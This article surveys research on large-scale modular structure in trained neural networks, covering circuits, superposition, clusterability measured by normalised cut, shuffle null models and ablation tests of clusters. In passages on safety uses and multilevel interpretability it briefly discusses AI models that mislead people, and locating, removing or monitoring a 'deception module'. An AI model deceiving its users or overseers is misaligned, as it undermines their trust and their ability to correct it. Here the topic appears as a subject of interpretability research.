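# Large-Scale Modular Structure in Trained Neural Networks and Top-Down Interpretability

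## Scales of structure in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers learned in training. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers do. Much of this research has focused on small pieces of networks, such as single neurons and the short chains of connections between them. Networks may also contain larger organised parts, as a body contains organs as well as cells. Such a part is usually called a module if it works, or can be studied, largely apart from the rest of the network. If trained networks do contain modules, researchers could use a rough map of them to choose which small pieces to study closely.

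### Weights, neurons and features

A neuron in a network is a unit that holds one number, its activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each connection from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next carries a weight, a number that training adjusts. A neuron's activation comes from multiplying each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adding up the results and passing the total through a simple function. In many networks that function sets negative totals to zero:

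a_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ij · a_i + b_j)

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i in the earlier layer, w_ij is the weight connecting it to neuron j, and b_j is a constant that training also sets. A single weight is the smallest scale of structure. It means almost nothing on its own, because its effect depends on what the neurons it connects respond to.

For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It found a neuron that responds to dog heads seen from any angle. This neuron draws on earlier neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Each of these is a feature, a property of the input or context that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, so the snout feature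 might be a single neuron, or 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. When a transformer processes "the dog barked", an early layer can write to the stream that the passage concerns a dog, and any later layer can read this. It is harder to draw a boundary around one part of a transformer because all the parts exchange information through the same stream.

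Features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no shared property that explains the mixture. They attribute it to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in many features. This makes the weights much harder to interpret, because a single weight connecting two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible relations.

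Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this. An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with separate entries for cat faces and car fronts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that neurons, whole layers and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions) are all poor units of analysis. The paper treats SAEs as an improvement, but a limited one, because an SAE reproduces the original activations imperfectly and a dictionary of features does not explain how the weights compute with those features.

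### Circuits, modules and bands of layers

A circuit is a small subgraph of a network that accounts for its behaviour on one task. One example consists of the eye, snout, fur and tongue detectors, the dog-head neuron and the weights between them. The circuits that Olah and colleagues studied often had fewer than a dozen features, few enough for a person to read an algorithm off the weights. To test their interpretation of the neurons that detect curves, they set all the weights by hand to match it, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

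Few circuits can be checked this thoroughly. Researchers more often use ablation, which means removing or replacing the activity of chosen components to see which behaviour changes. For example, if the dog-head neuron stops activating when the snout detectors are set to zero, it depends on them.

Modules are larger than circuits. A hypothetical animal module in InceptionV1 would include the circuits for dog heads, cat faces and paws but not those for cars and buildings. The largest divisions within a network are bands of adjacent layers that share a role. In image classifiers, early layers detect edges and textures, and later ones detect more complex features. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites a comparable finding that, when language models reason step by step, the mechanisms for learning from examples in the prompt appear abruptly in the later half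 of the layers. A more recent candidate is the J-space, a set of activations that may serve as a shared workspace in the middle layers of Anthropic's model Claude. The scales are not strictly nested, since a circuit can cross several bands and a module could include a few neurons from every layer.

### Structural and functional modules

Researchers use "module" to mean two things that need not coincide. A structural module is a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to other units. Researchers can find one from the weights alone. A functional module is a group of units that is necessary for one kind of task and largely unnecessary for others. Finding one requires running the network and, ideally, damaging it.

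Designers can build modules into a network's architecture, but modules can also emerge during training without being built in, which is called emergent modularity. The two can mix. Voss and colleagues found in *Branch Specialization* (2021) that when designers split layers into parallel branches, training tends to gather related features in the same branch.

A small experiment shows how far a network's functional divisions can differ from its structural ones. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. One obvious way to divide the work was for each half to recognise its own digit and pass on a single bit, odd or even. Each half was densely connected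 internally, and they varied the fraction p of possible connections that existed between the halves.

They measured structural modularity with a standard quantity, Q, which compares the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share that would fall there if one rewired the network at random. For two equal halves it comes to

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

so that Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the links between the halves disappear. To measure function, Béna and Goodman compared how well each half served to recognise its own digit and the other half's digit. They did this in three ways. They retrained a narrow readout attached to one half, they searched for the 5 per cent of weights that best recognised a given digit and counted how many lay in each half, and they checked how much a half's activity changed when only one of the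 digits did.

At Q = 0.35, which corresponds to about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections, the networks showed little to no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when roughly 100 of 10,000 possible connections remained in each direction. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), by the same researchers, used halves of 25 neurons and included ablation among its measures. It again found only weak specialisation at Q above 0.4. Specialisation also depended on factors that Q does not measure. It increased when neurons were scarce and weakened when the two digits tended to match, because knowing one digit then revealed much about the other. Clustered weights may accompany distinct functions more often in larger networks than in these toy ones, but researchers would still need to test for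 those functions rather than infer them from the clustering.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 tasks from cognitive neuroscience. Two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, have no requirements in common. For this pair, they looked for two parts of the network's activity such that zeroing the first harmed only one task and zeroing the second harmed only the other. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

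The search had three levels of flexibility. The strictest could only sort neurons into groups. The next could rotate the activation space before dividing it, and the loosest could apply any invertible linear map, within a bound on how unevenly the map stretched the space. In networks built on tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, grouping neurons by their apparent specialisation gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and a search for a better grouping reached 0.08. Rotation raised the score to 0.37 and the general linear map to 0.47. The two tasks relied on separable parts of the activity, but these parts were directions involving multiple neurons, not groups of neurons. Saha and colleagues did not look for clusters in the weights. Still, a structural module is a group of neurons, and no grouping they tried could separate the tasks.

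More freedom makes it easier to find some separation, so they scored the separation by ablation on data held out from the search. Their evidence from ordinary pretrained models is weaker. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, they found one subspace for a picture's content and another for its artistic style, but they checked only which images lay close together in each subspace and did not remove either one to test the effect.

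Superposition, in which features share neurons, does not rule out modules of this sort. Two computations can each spread over every neuron in a layer and still occupy separate directions, so an experimenter can disrupt one without disrupting the other.

### Why look above circuits

The most obvious reason to look for large-scale structure is that large language models contain millions of neurons and, because of superposition, probably many more features, so a full catalogue of their circuits would be too long for anyone to use. Voss and colleagues compared studying circuits to an anatomy that covers only tiny veins, and asked whether networks also have a "heart", a "respiratory system" or a "brain region". In an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) returns to this question and hopes that features have an organisation of their own, much as a database with millions of entries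 remains understandable because it has a structure.

Olah had some evidence for this. Curve detectors come in families whose members differ only in orientation, and the weights between them follow the same pattern. If features connect more closely to related features than to unrelated ones, larger groupings should be visible in the weights. Olah also explained why these groupings might be hard to see in language models. Features that share neurons interfere least when they are unrelated, so superposition would tend to spread related features across different neurons and put unrelated ones on the same neurons. A neuron-by-neuron map would then look disordered even if the features were well organised.

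The essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* describes two ways to simplify the function f that a network computes. One is to restrict f to a few inputs and explain those exactly, as researchers did when they traced how GPT-2, a small language model, identifies which person in a sentence receives an object. The other is to keep all the inputs and predict only coarse properties of the outputs. Most interpretability research has been of the first kind, and the essay gives practical reasons for doing more of the second. Researchers should probably study a part of the network that models human psychology before one that handles simple perception, but they can set that priority only once they have roughly divided the network into parts. This division would also let many people work on the network at the same time.

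Modules might have a more direct use in safety. Neuroscientists located brain regions for language and memory long before they could explain how those regions work. Similarly, if structural modules in a network carry out distinct functions, developers might find the region behind a trait such as deception, set its weights to zero and retrain the rest of the network to recover any useful abilities lost with it. Even crude monitoring of the region's activity could provide a warning. Both uses assume that the network has a module for the trait, and removal also assumes that retraining would not rebuild it. Béna and Goodman's result is a reason for caution about inferring a module's function from the network's structure.

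### The dog-head argument and the multilevel reply

Bottom-up analysis identifies a network's small parts first, then explains the whole in terms of them. Top-down analysis starts from a behaviour or a coarse division of the network and narrows to the parts responsible. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers take components and ask what each one does, from concept-based work, in which they take a concept and look for the components that represent it.

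Olah is interested in organs, but he argues against starting from the top. He gives the example of a researcher who expects InceptionV1 to contain a dog-head detector and tests each layer with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The layer just before the dog-head neuron has detectors only for parts such as snouts, fur and eyes. A weighted sum of their activations still predicts a dog head very accurately, because the parts nearly always appear together. The researcher would therefore place the dog-head detector one layer too early, even though the hypothesis was reasonable and the probe results strongly supported it.

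Ablation does not easily settle the matter. Erasing the direction that the probe found will make the later dog-head neuron respond less in either case, because it also erases some of the snout and fur signals. The researcher has to look at the parts themselves, or at the weights that combine them. Larger searches have the same problem. Someone looking for a deception module could easily find components that track fiction or other people's beliefs, because those components are active in many of the same texts.

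Olah wants low-level work to come first, as a foundation to which researchers can reduce higher-level claims when they need to check them. Mathematicians rarely reason from axioms and programmers rarely think in machine instructions, but both can fall back on them. Starting at the low level limits the scope of the results, because a claim about a small circuit covers very little of what a model does.

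*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes studying networks at several levels at once. The levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does, which is add up prices, and why addition is the right operation for a shop. The level of algorithm and representation covers how it adds, for example by using decimal digits and carrying from one column to the next. The level of implementation covers the physical parts, which could be toothed wheels or transistors. Someone who didn't know that the machine adds would make slow progress taking it apart wheel by wheel, but knowing that it adds isn't enough to work out how it does so.

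Deception, which the paper discusses in detail, can be studied at the same levels. Researchers can ask in which situations a model misleads people and what this achieves, which internal representations the deception relies on (such as those of what is true or what the listener believes), and which units and weights carry those representations. Findings at each level constrain the others. In the dog-head case, the researcher uses the top-down hypothesis to decide what to look for, then examines the weights between the two layers to find where the parts combine. On this view, Olah's example is a warning against accepting a top-down result unchecked, but top-down search is still useful as a source of hypotheses.

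That seems the stronger position, partly because bottom-up methods also produce illusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which SAEs and circuit-finding methods gave plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

### Four tests for a claimed module

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment. Researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Module-finding needs the same kind of control, because a clustering algorithm will divide almost any network into clusters. A null model is a randomised comparison, such as a network with shuffled weights, that shows how much structure would appear by chance. The choice of null model matters, since the paper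 describes effects that look large compared with pure chance but ordinary compared with a randomised network of the same architecture. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a checkpoint from partway through training, and each comparison tests a different explanation of where the structure came from.

A claimed module should also pass a causal test. Saha and colleagues use double dissociation, which requires two groups of neurons with opposite effects. If removing one group harms arithmetic more than grammar, arithmetic may simply be the more fragile skill. Researchers can rule this out only by finding a second group whose removal harms grammar more than arithmetic. A part can also matter in normal operation yet show no effect under ablation, because networks often contain redundant pathways that compensate for its loss.

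Modules may also differ across models and training runs. Training starts from random weights, so a second run can distribute the same abilities differently. Because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, researchers have to compare modules by role, checking whether one for the same function appears again at a similar depth and size. Published explanations are often unstable across models and runs, and some change with minor choices in the analysis of a single network. If modules do recur, researchers can apply work on one model to the next instead of mapping every important model from scratch.

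The last test is whether the result holds in large models. Béna and Goodman's networks had at most 200 neurons in their two halves, and the language models that Saha and colleagues examined had 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Superposition is one reason to doubt that findings from small networks will carry over to large ones. Olah took most of his examples of larger structure from image classifiers because superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models, though he expected language models to have it too.

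## Clusters in the weights of image classifiers

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) looked for structural modules in the weights of small image classifiers. They split each network into groups of neurons and measured whether the split was cleaner than chance would produce. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) replaced this paper with *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which repeated the tests on more architectures, including well-known ImageNet classifiers. Other researchers had already sorted neurons into modules but had not compared trained networks with untrained or shuffled ones.

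### Turning a network into a graph

The networks in the 2020 paper were multilayer perceptrons, in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They had 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), four layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs (one for each class).

The researchers made a graph with a node for each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, and an edge between each pair of connected neurons. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight. The graph leaves out biases and any neuron that has lost all its connections. Neurons in the same layer never share an edge, so a cluster confined to one layer would have no internal connections, and useful clusters have to span at least two layers.

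Convolutional networks need a different graph because they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each node is a channel, which is one filter's output across all positions. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that connect them.

### The normalised cut

The researchers scored each division by its normalised cut, or n-cut. A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges. For each cluster, one takes the weight of the edges that leave it and divides by the total degree of its neurons. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions:

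n-cut(X_1, …, X_k) = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the weight of the edges between cluster X_i and all other neurons, and vol(X_i) is the cluster's total degree. A low n-cut means that most of the edge weight is within clusters.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two outputs, y1 and y2. The rows of its weight matrix are the inputs and the columns are the outputs:

[[3, 1], [1, 3]]

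Every neuron has degree 4. The best two-way division puts x1 with y1 and x2 with y2. Each cluster then has a total degree of 8, and the two edges of weight 1 connect the clusters, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5.

Shuffling the same four weights can give [[3, 3], [1, 1]]. The best division still pairs x1 with one output and x2 with the other, but edges with a total weight of 4 now cross between the clusters. The clusters have total degrees of 10 and 6, so the n-cut rises to 4/10 + 4/6, or about 1.07. Separating x2 from everything else would cut a weight of only 2, but the n-cut would be worse, at 2/2 + 2/14 or about 1.14, because x2's cluster would have no internal weight. Dividing by total degree discourages such lopsided splits.

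If we choose a cluster at random, then choose one of its neurons' connections with probability proportional to its weight, the chance that the connection leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by the number of clusters. This chance is 25 per cent in the first example and about 53 per cent in the shuffled one.

### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical for all but small networks, so the researchers used an approximation called spectral clustering. It uses the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A contains the edge weights, D is a diagonal matrix of the degrees and I is the identity matrix. If each neuron is assigned a number, multiplying by D⁻¹A replaces each number with the weighted average of the neighbouring neurons' numbers. The eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹A with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments that this averaging changes least, so strongly connected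 neurons have similar values in them.

To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses them as coordinates, so each neuron becomes a point in k-dimensional space. A standard method, k-means, then groups nearby points. In the first example, the first eigenvector has the same value for all four neurons. The second has +1 for x1 and y1 and −1 for x2 and y2, which is the division found above. Averaging halves these values but does not change their signs. For instance, x1 goes from 1 to (3 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/4 = 0.5.

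The reported n-cut of a network is the score of whatever division this procedure finds. A better division may exist.

### Small networks against their shuffles

To judge whether a trained network's n-cut was low, Filan, Hod and colleagues made 320 shuffled copies of the network by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer. They clustered each copy in the same way and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than all 320.

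They trained networks on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, converted to greyscale). After ordinary training they pruned each network, gradually setting 90 per cent of its weights to zero while training continued. They expected pruning to promote modularity because biologists have suggested that pressure to limit connections makes living systems modular. They trained a second set of networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. With four clusters, the average scores were as follows.

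| Dataset | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45. The Fashion-MNIST result is the clearest. CIFAR-10 without dropout is the main exception, with five of the ten networks less clusterable than all of their own shuffles. Poor performance cannot fully explain this. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 42 per cent of test images correctly with or without dropout, yet nine of those with dropout passed the comparison with their shuffles.

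The results were similar with seven or ten clusters, but not with two. In a two-way split, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies, while nine of ten CIFAR-10 networks did. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks probably failed because the best two-way split separates early layers from late ones. If the connections in every layer had the same average strength, cutting these networks between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34, close to the MNIST networks' 0.33. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the total weight of each layer, so the shuffled copies can be split in the same place with the same n-cut.

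### Pruning, dropout and learning

Pruning lowered the n-cut of trained networks, but much of this was a direct effect of having fewer connections. In the 2021 experiments, which used 12 clusters, pruning lowered the average n-cut of ordinary MNIST perceptrons from 10.02 to 8.88 and that of their shuffled copies from 10.17 to 9.18. But the gap between trained and shuffled networks widened from about 0.14 to 0.30, so pruning also seems to have left the remaining weights in a more clustered arrangement.

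Dropout had a larger and more surprising effect, lowering the n-cut on all three datasets. A network trained with dropout cannot rely on any single neuron, so one might expect each neuron to spread its weights widely and blur the clusters. Neither paper offers a tested explanation for the lower n-cuts. L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, worked against clustering. None of the perceptrons trained with it on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles. L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights, had mixed effects and sometimes produced n-cuts near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks because the scores gave little information about the remaining neurons.

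The 2020 researchers trained networks on images of random noise with random labels to find out whether training alone creates clusters. Networks given 60,000 of these images could not learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Networks given only 3,000 could memorise the labels if trained without dropout. All ten networks that memorised them were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 1.88, the same as for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. This suggests that clusters form as a network fits its data, rather than as an automatic effect of the training algorithm. It also weakens the case that clusters correspond to natural parts of a task, since random labels have no such parts.

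In the 2021 follow-up, Filan and colleagues tested that case more directly by training networks to output the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side. A network could process the two halves separately and combine the results at the end. In a control version, both digits were the same and the network only had to identify that digit. After pruning, the n-cuts of the networks trained to add were on average 0.72 below those of their shuffled versions, compared with 0.11 for the control. With items of clothing in place of digits, however, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35. Training on a mixture of two unrelated datasets also did not produce lower n-cuts than training on each one alone. The structure of the task seems to affect clustering, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer that structure from the clusters.

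### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

The results for perceptrons did not carry over well to small convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues trained networks with three convolutional layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. After pruning, none of them beat all 50 shuffles, whichever regularisation they used. Before pruning, only those trained with L2 regularisation consistently beat all 50.

They then trained a version of VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Without pruning, only one of 25 networks beat all its shuffles. With pruning, all five networks trained with dropout alone did, as did four of the five trained with both dropout and L2 regularisation. The networks trained with dropout alone averaged 6.34, against 7.98 for their shuffles, one of the largest gaps in either paper. Dropout is a standard part of training this network, but pruning is not, so the result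 is weak evidence about VGG networks as people normally train them.

The ImageNet results are more relevant to ordinary practice, because other researchers had trained these six networks for accuracy, not for clustering. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99 of its shuffles. Most of the differences were small. ResNet-18 had an n-cut of 7.90, 7 per cent lower than the average of 8.51 for its shuffles. The two VGG networks were 4 to 5 per cent below their averages, and ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 were only about 1 per cent below. The paper covers only one trained copy of each network, so it does not show whether a second training run would give similar clusters.

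Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut of the six, at 2.91. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which splits many layers into parallel branches by design. Its shuffled copies scored nearly the same, at 2.94, so emergent modularity accounts for very little of the low score.

### What a shuffle keeps and what it destroys

Shuffling the weights within each layer preserves how many are zero and how large the others are. If a trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the difference must therefore come from how the weights are arranged. But several kinds of arrangement could produce that difference, and some have little to do with modules.

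The clustering may come from which connections survive pruning, with the exact sizes of their weights hardly mattering. To test this, Filan, Hod and colleagues ran a second shuffle that rearranged the nonzero weights but kept the same connections. For MNIST networks with dropout, the average n-cut was about 2.04 under the full shuffle, 1.90 under this stricter one and 1.84 in the trained networks, so the pattern of surviving connections explains about two-thirds of the difference. The choice of shuffle matters even more for the ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout. All ten had a lower n-cut than every ordinary shuffle, but none had a lower n-cut than all 320 stricter shuffles. Depending on the network, between 3 and 25 per cent of the stricter shuffles had an n-cut at least as low as the trained network's.

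Neither shuffle preserves the degree of each neuron. In the worked example, shuffling raised the degree of x1 from 4 to 6 and lowered that of x2 from 4 to 2. If every neuron had to keep its original degree, the four weights could only be arranged as [[3, 1], [1, 3]] or its mirror image [[1, 3], [3, 1]]. Both have an n-cut of 0.5, so the network would no longer look unusual. Four weights are too few to prove anything, but real networks could have the same problem. They may have a few neurons with very strong connections and many with weak ones, whereas a shuffle spreads the strength evenly.

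This could mislead in either direction. After L1 regularisation and pruning, MNIST perceptrons had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged only 2.72. Training had probably concentrated the large weights on a few neurons, and shuffling scattered them into small groups with almost no links to the rest. Such groups give a very low n-cut, but they are unlikely to be a meaningful modular structure.

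Researchers who study brain networks commonly use null models that preserve each node's degree. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) explains that this prevents highly connected nodes from inflating a modularity score. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) describes a version for weighted networks that also approximately preserves the total weight at each node. The choice of null model can change a study's conclusion. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), artificial networks wired like a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system, appeared to do better than simple random networks, but the advantage disappeared when the random networks had the same degrees.

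A shuffle that preserves degrees can be too weak a baseline for brain networks, because it permits many long-distance connections that a real brain could not support. The layered shuffle avoids a similar problem because it never connects neurons that the architecture keeps apart. A better test for image classifiers would probably combine the two, keeping every weight in its layer and every neuron's degree close to its original value.

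### Monolithic networks and hidden clusters

Filan, Hod and colleagues described their trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The n-cut, read as a probability, shows that about half the weight attached to a typical cluster in a pruned MNIST network without dropout led out of the cluster, compared with around 60 per cent in an untrained network. Even in the most clusterable set, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, about 43 per cent led out. A researcher studying one of these clusters in isolation would miss much of its input and output.

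A network could look monolithic for two reasons. It may have no modules, or it may have modules that a graph of neurons cannot show. Olah's argument that superposition would scatter related features across neurons is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, and a small change to the worked example shows how it could happen. Suppose x1 carries one feature and x2 carries another, with these weights to the outputs:

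[[3, 3], [1, −1]]

The graph drops the minus sign, so it is identical to that of the shuffled example, with an n-cut of 1.07. But adding the outputs gives only 6 times x1, and subtracting y2 from y1 gives only 2 times x2, so later neurons could use either feature without interference from the other (ignoring the step that sets negative totals to zero). The network still has modules, but they consist of directions, as in the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied.

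This example has only two features in two neurons, so it does not involve superposition. When there are more features than neurons, some features must share neurons, and the problem is likely to be worse. A low n-cut is therefore evidence of structural modules if the null model is good enough, but a high n-cut is weak evidence against modules in general. The two papers did not measure superposition, so their results cannot show how much it affected their networks.

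They also did not establish what most of the clusters do, and the 2020 paper says it gave almost no understanding of their specific functions. Filan's later dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, argues that modularity needs some functional relevance to be useful. In experiments that disabled clusters, only some of the clusters mattered much.

### Later measurements on larger models

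The clusterability papers report early results on image classifiers, most of them tiny. Later work has also looked for clusters in transformers, and the results depend heavily on how a connection is defined.

Researchers have continued to find weak clustering in graphs of individual neurons. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that only about 60 per cent of the squared weight in a CIFAR-10 network lay within its two clusters, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They reported similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

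Untrained models are another useful control at this scale. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) selected the neurons most specific to each kind of input in an image transformer and in the language model Mistral 7B, then did the same in randomly initialised copies. The groups of neurons overlapped in a surprisingly similar pattern before and after training, although training increased the overlap between some related categories, such as two classes of vehicle. Architecture and data can evidently produce some apparent specialisation before training.

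Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, also used only weights but measured connections between directions. Each attention head writes to some directions of the residual stream and reads from others. If W is the matrix through which one head writes and R the matrix through which a later head reads, the strength of their connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the later head is sensitive to the directions that the earlier one uses most. Because the formula divides by the size of both matrices, a head does not score highly just for having large weights. The null model randomly rotates one head's directions relative to the other's, which gives an average C² of exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream.

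Across seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs were far from this chance level, some strongly coupled and others less connected than random directions would be. Wang also used the map to group heads into communities. In one model, a single community contained all five induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating that community removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from its context. The comparison with image classifiers is loose because the nodes are heads, but the finding shows that weights can contain recognisable groups even when components share a residual stream.

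Some groups of neurons can also be found despite superposition. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, with edges based on activity rather than weights. Two neurons have a strong edge if a gradient-based estimate ranks both among the most influential on the same prompts more often than would be expected from how often each ranks there individually. This correction addresses the same problem as a degree-preserving null model, since a neuron that is influential everywhere would otherwise seem connected to everything.

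The method found thousands of candidate groups. In one, six neurons, one in each of six layers, promoted words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Most predictions barely changed when Shilov and colleagues removed all of those layers' neurons outside the attention heads except these six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. But groups of up to 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on only 3.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that the remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many more neurons, or groups that their search missed.

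## Whether clusters and subnetworks have separate functions

Strong connections within a group of neurons do not show that the group has its own function. In Béna and Goodman's work, for example, the two halves of a network barely specialised despite strong connections within each half. A clustering algorithm will also usually group neurons that duplicate one another, because their connections are similar, even if together they do no more than one neuron could. A single computation may run through several clusters, and two computations may use the same neurons through different weights.

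To find out what a group of neurons does, researchers can remove it and measure how much the network's performance drops, or start from a task and search for the weights needed to perform it. They can also ignore the connections and group neurons by how they behave.

### Removing clusters

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* includes an early test of this kind, on one small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers found ten clusters and split each one by layer, because removing a whole cluster would do serious damage whatever its function. They then disabled each of the 24 resulting subclusters in turn and, as a control, 100 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They counted a subcluster as important if it made up at least 5 per cent of its layer and disabling it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than disabling any of the 100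 random groups did.

Nine of the 24 passed. The most damaging one to remove contained a quarter of the first layer's neurons. Removing it lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, while removing a random group of the same size lowered it by 0.4 points on average.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the test to larger networks, including ImageNet classifiers. They clustered neurons by their weights or by correlations in their activity, and did this either for the whole network at once or layer by layer. They compared each subcluster with 19 random groups on two properties that they would expect of a group with its own subtask. The first, importance, is the accuracy that the network loses without the group. The second, coherence, is how consistently the group's neurons respond to the same features of the input. They measured coherence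 in three ways:

- The class range is the gap between the largest and smallest accuracy drop across classes. It is large if the group matters much more for some classes than for others.
- The visualisation score is the strength of the group's response to an image optimised to excite all its neurons together.
- The output entropy is the network's uncertainty about which class that image belongs to. Low entropy suggests that the group serves one class.

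Hod and colleagues did not report how many individual subclusters passed. They combined the results for each network into one number,

F = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_i

where n is the number of subclusters and p_i is close to 0 if subcluster i beats most of its random groups. A subcluster that beats all 19 has a p of 0.025 and adds 3.69 to the sum. One that loses to all 19 has a p of 0.975 and adds only 0.03. Chance alone gives an F of about 0.98. If half of a network's subclusters beat every random group and the other half lost to every one, F would be 1.86, well above chance. A high F therefore means that the clustering found some unusual groups, and the typical group may still be unremarkable. For this reason they also compared the average subcluster with the average random group.

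They tested each measure on five networks with four clustering methods, which makes 20 combinations.

| Measure | F significantly above chance | Average subcluster clearly beat random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Coherence: visualisation score | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Coherence: class range | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Coherence: output entropy | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Clustering reliably found some groups that mattered more than expected by chance, but in most combinations the average group did not. The groups also tended to share visual features without serving particular classes. On average, removing a subcluster spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random group.

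The highest visualisation scores warrant some caution because they came from clusters based on activity, in a network trained on CIFAR-10. An algorithm that groups neurons because they are active together will naturally produce groups that one image can excite. Clusters based on weights avoid this problem, and they still scored roughly 10 to 20 per cent above random groups in both VGG networks trained on ImageNet.

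Hod and colleagues got a better idea of what a cluster might do by returning to a simpler task, adding two side-by-side digits. They plotted which pixels each first-layer cluster responded to. Almost every cluster favoured one half of the image, more strongly than random groups did. The clusters therefore divide the work in a recognisable way, but the task was designed to have such a division.

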